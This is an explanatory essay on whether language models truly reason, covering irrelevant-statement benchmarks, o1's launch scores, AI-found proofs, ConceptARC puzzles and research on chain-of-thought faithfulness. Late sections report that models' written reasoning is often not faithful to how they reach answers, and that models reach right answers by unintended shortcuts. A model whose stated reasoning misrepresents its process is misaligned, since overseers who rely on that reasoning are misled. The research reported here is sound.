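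They then had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether each statement was irrelevant, and kept the 117 that passed. One of these, in a problem about a later month, was that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February. They dropped a statement that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

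Apple's study also included GPT-4o, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The result suggests that a badly chosen statement can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that ignores clearly irrelevant information. It doesn't show that Apple's statements were badly chosen, because nobody outside Apple could check them.

The filtering also raises doubts. Opus 4.6 judged the statements as well, and the two models often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of the problems and the other 36%. Their agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The drops were indistinguishable from zero whichever model did the filtering, but both models may have favoured obviously irrelevant statements, which make a problem fairer but also make it an easier test of whether a model can tell what matters.

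The examples that Apple did publish are mixed evidence of faulty reasoning. In one, the question is how much more ten loaves of sourdough at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but the "if" suggests that the donation matters, and o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items to get $39. o1-preview's mistake on another problem is harder to excuse. Liam buys 24 erasers that "now cost" $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90.

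### Better prompts and the missing human comparison

The models' defenders hoped that better prompts would fix these failures. Apple's researchers had already tried two changes to the prompt. In one, the eight solved examples were all versions of the problem the model had to answer, without the irrelevant statement. In the other, the examples came from different GSM-NoOp problems, and each solution ignored the irrelevant statement. Neither change helped Llama3-8b noticeably, although some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better with the first kind of prompt.

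This counts against the defenders, but it is also a problem for the view that models merely match patterns. Eight solutions to the same problem are about as good a pattern as anyone could supply, and as Ivanova and colleagues point out, a model that fails to use them seems to be bad at pattern-matching too. They suggest plainly warning models that some of the information may be irrelevant, which would test the defenders' proposal more directly.

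Testing people on the same problems would help more than trying another prompt. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that people with pen and paper would very rarely make mistakes in calculations this simple, but they give no measurements, and calculation errors aren't the main issue with GSM-NoOp. If careful adults answered 190 to the kiwi problem and $291 to Liam's, it would be hard to blame the models' mistakes on the wording. If many of them answered 185, the kiwi problem would be a poor test of reasoning for models too. The 2026 repeat doesn't settle this, because it used language models to decide which statements a reasonable reader would ignore.

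## Evidence from new problems and from the models' written reasoning

The claim that language models have reached the level of reasoning goes back to a five-level scale OpenAI drew up in 2024 to track its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people. The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. OpenAI showed the scale to its employees on 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS, a news site summarising a Bloomberg report. PYMNTS describes "Reasoners" as systems that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes a looser phrase from OpenAI's document, "human-level problem-solving". OpenAI's leaders told staff that month that their systems were still at level 1 but "on the cusp" of level 2.

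o1 came out two months later. On 18 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its reasoning was taking the company to the beginning of level 2, as reported in Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). By the company's developer conference in October, which Latent Space transcribed, he was saying that OpenAI had "clearly got to level two" with o1.

A model could reach this level by adapting memorised patterns, if it did so well enough.

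### o1's scores at launch

OpenAI published these results on 12 September 2024. Except in the last row, they are percentages of problems solved with one attempt each.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, an exam for the strongest US high-school maths students | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
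| Codeforces programming contests (percentile among human competitors) | 11 | 62 | 89 |

OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions, and o1 outscored them. This result is the closest match to the "doctorate" wording of level 2, though OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better at only some of the problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

The new training clearly added something, since o1 solved eight times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but the scores don't show whether o1 learned better methods or got better at using memorised ones. Even a new exam wouldn't settle this, because exam questions mostly call for techniques that have appeared in many earlier exams.

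### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. These problems are a much stricter test of reasoning because they had no known solutions for a model to retrieve.

One of these is the unit distance problem. You place some dots on a sheet of paper and try to get as many pairs as possible exactly an inch apart. Nine dots in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12, as explained in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid of n points gives about this many pairs, where C is a constant:

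n^(1 + C / log log n)

As n grows, C / log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs, and for nearly 80 years most mathematicians agreed.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although δ is tiny, it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than the grid by as large a factor as you like.

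Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, the numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more unit distances, and used existing theory to show that the systems it needed exist. Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies.

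The other case is 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. You have n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations can take 2^n attempts, about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. Better algorithms are faster, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time must still be exponential, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

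Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For example, an exponent proportional to n / log n would be small enough, while 0.001n would not. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. There is also a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI independently reported a similar result from one of its models at about the same time.

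### What the new solutions show about reasoning

Neither model can have recited a stored solution. Most of what people had written about the unit distance problem assumed that Erdős was right, so the training text would, if anything, have made the wrong answer more likely. A model that simply favoured likely text, as GPT-4 often did when decoding ciphers, should have tried to prove the conjecture instead of refuting it.

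The models may still have retrieved the ideas they used. In an article for the Mathematical Association of America, a mathematician who once wrote a paper with Erdős argued that OpenAI's model used ideas that mathematicians had already explored. In his view, the model's contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until one worked. He also said that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

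That seems right, but it doesn't count for much against the model, because human mathematicians also build most proofs from known tools. Mitchell's definition requires an ability that extends beyond particular examples, and using deep results about number systems to answer a question about dots on a page is a good case of that. A system with no abstract methods probably could not have produced either proof.

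These results don't show how reliable the models are. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement doesn't give the number that the model failed to solve. Claude wrote 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, on the way to its algorithm, which may have included many failed attempts. One correct proof shows what a model can do at its best, but we can't infer from it how often the same model would be misled by an irrelevant remark about small kiwis.

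The proofs also reveal little about how the models found them. Hexagon, the site that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts". This may not matter much for a proof, because Lean can confirm it is correct even if nobody fully understands it, but the answers to most questions people ask chatbots can't be checked this way.

### Checking the rule as well as the answer

In later work, Mitchell and her colleagues tried to find out how models reach their answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the senior author, used a set of 480 visual puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers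 built each puzzle around a simple concept, such as inside versus outside.

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models received the puzzles as images or as text that used a digit for each colour. In an earlier study, people got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt. Given the puzzles as text, o3 did better than that, while Claude and Gemini did worse.

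Beger and colleagues then read the rules and sorted them by whether they captured the intended concept, worked for some other reason, or were wrong. As an invented example, suppose a puzzle is about removing the smallest object, which always happens to have the colour with the highest digit. "Delete the highest digit" would then give the right grid without any notion of size or objects. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

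With images, the models did much worse, but accuracy now understated their ability, because they often understood the puzzle and then failed to produce the right grid. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

The comparison with humans is less certain than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of these were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured grids instead of digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts with digits. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning a specific inference from high scores on the text version to humanlike abstraction,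 and the results do undermine that inference.

Downes (2025) raised a more basic objection after reading Mitchell's October 2025 article on the study, *Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?* More than one rule always fits a few examples, so the solver has to guess which one the puzzle's author intended. This is a fair point about the word "correct". An unintended rule that fits all the examples is neither a logical mistake nor a memorised solution. But it suggests that the model's method may fail on other puzzles about the same concept.

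A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on memorisation. Beger and colleagues took the public test puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two harder sets of the same kind, and replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, was substantially less accurate with symbols on both sets, in each of two runs. The researchers think that training on such puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits, though they call the result preliminary. Another possible explanation is that rows of punctuation break into tokens less evenly than rows of digits, which would make them harder for a model to read. Even so, a model released well after o1 showed the kind of weakness that Mitchell described in 2024.

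Another of Mitchell's studies tested people as well as models, which Apple's did not. Lewis and Mitchell altered analogy problems that GPT models had solved well. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), people maintained their performance on most of the altered versions, while the GPT models struggled.

### Does the chain of thought do the work?

The ConceptARC study treats the rules that models state as evidence of how they solved the puzzles, but a model might produce a grid one way and then write down a rule that merely sounds plausible. The same doubt applies to chains of thought. If a model's written steps accurately recorded how it reached its answer, we could settle much of the debate by reading them.

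Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments that suggest models' right answers often don't depend on valid written reasoning. In 2025, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University trained a model on incorrect or irrelevant reasoning text instead of correct text, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When the researchers trained it only on correct reasoning, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave the right solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

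The result with dots is compatible with the cipher experiments if writing extra tokens can help a model in more than one way. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 lost nearly all the benefit of its chain of thought when it had to write asterisks instead of letters. Sometimes a model needs the content of an earlier step, such as a decoded letter, but under other conditions it may need only the extra computation that comes with producing more tokens.

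Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied openly available reasoning models on benchmark maths questions. They found that between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. This is good evidence that the written reasoning contains a lot of padding, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on the answer, since the same figures imply that 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Many people's rough working could also lose half its lines without changing the answer.

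Training gives little reason to expect faithful chains of thought, because reinforcement learning commonly rewards a chain for ending in the right answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful ones. Whether a chain of thought looks sensible or muddled is therefore poor evidence of whether the model reasons. This is a good reason to keep using robustness tests, which depend only on the answers.

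### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute in 2026

Apple's researchers returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Kambhampati thinks that Apple found a real limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models have raised this limit but not removed it. Rerunning Apple's tests on current models with increasingly long problems would help decide between the two explanations. If Kambhampati is right, accuracy should still collapse, but on longer problems than before.

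The two also disagree about what a reasoning model is doing when it succeeds. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words can make the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training even if they don't describe any reasoning. He doesn't deny that the results are impressive, and said of the unit distance proof that "we are in wondrous times".

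His hypothesis explains the experiments with irrelevant text well. It also explains why models have improved steadily at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results and training can reward the correct ones. It explains the unit distance proof less well. The model could have retrieved each theorem it used, but it also had to choose the theorems, adapt them to a problem they had never been applied to, and fit them into a long argument with no fatal gaps. If approximate retrieval includes all of that, it is unclear how it differs from reasoning as Mitchell defines it.

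Bubeck holds that the model is "reasoning like a human would". As evidence he cited its chain of thought on the unit distance problem, which he said anyone could read. However, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of the company's models. The summary can show which ideas the model tried, but not whether it thinks as people do. Given the experiments on irrelevant text, even the raw chain of thought would leave room for doubt. The proof is much better evidence of the model's ability than the summary is of humanlike thinking.

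Mitchell agrees with parts of both views. She told Quanta Magazine that the approach works, but that the text models write isn't necessarily faithful to their internal processing and much of it can be removed. She compared reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists find useful although nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because that would let people trust these systems even in fields where they can't check the results. Mathematicians can use the proof checker Lean to catch a false step, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute or symptoms usually has no equivalent and has to hope that the model's method works for their case too.
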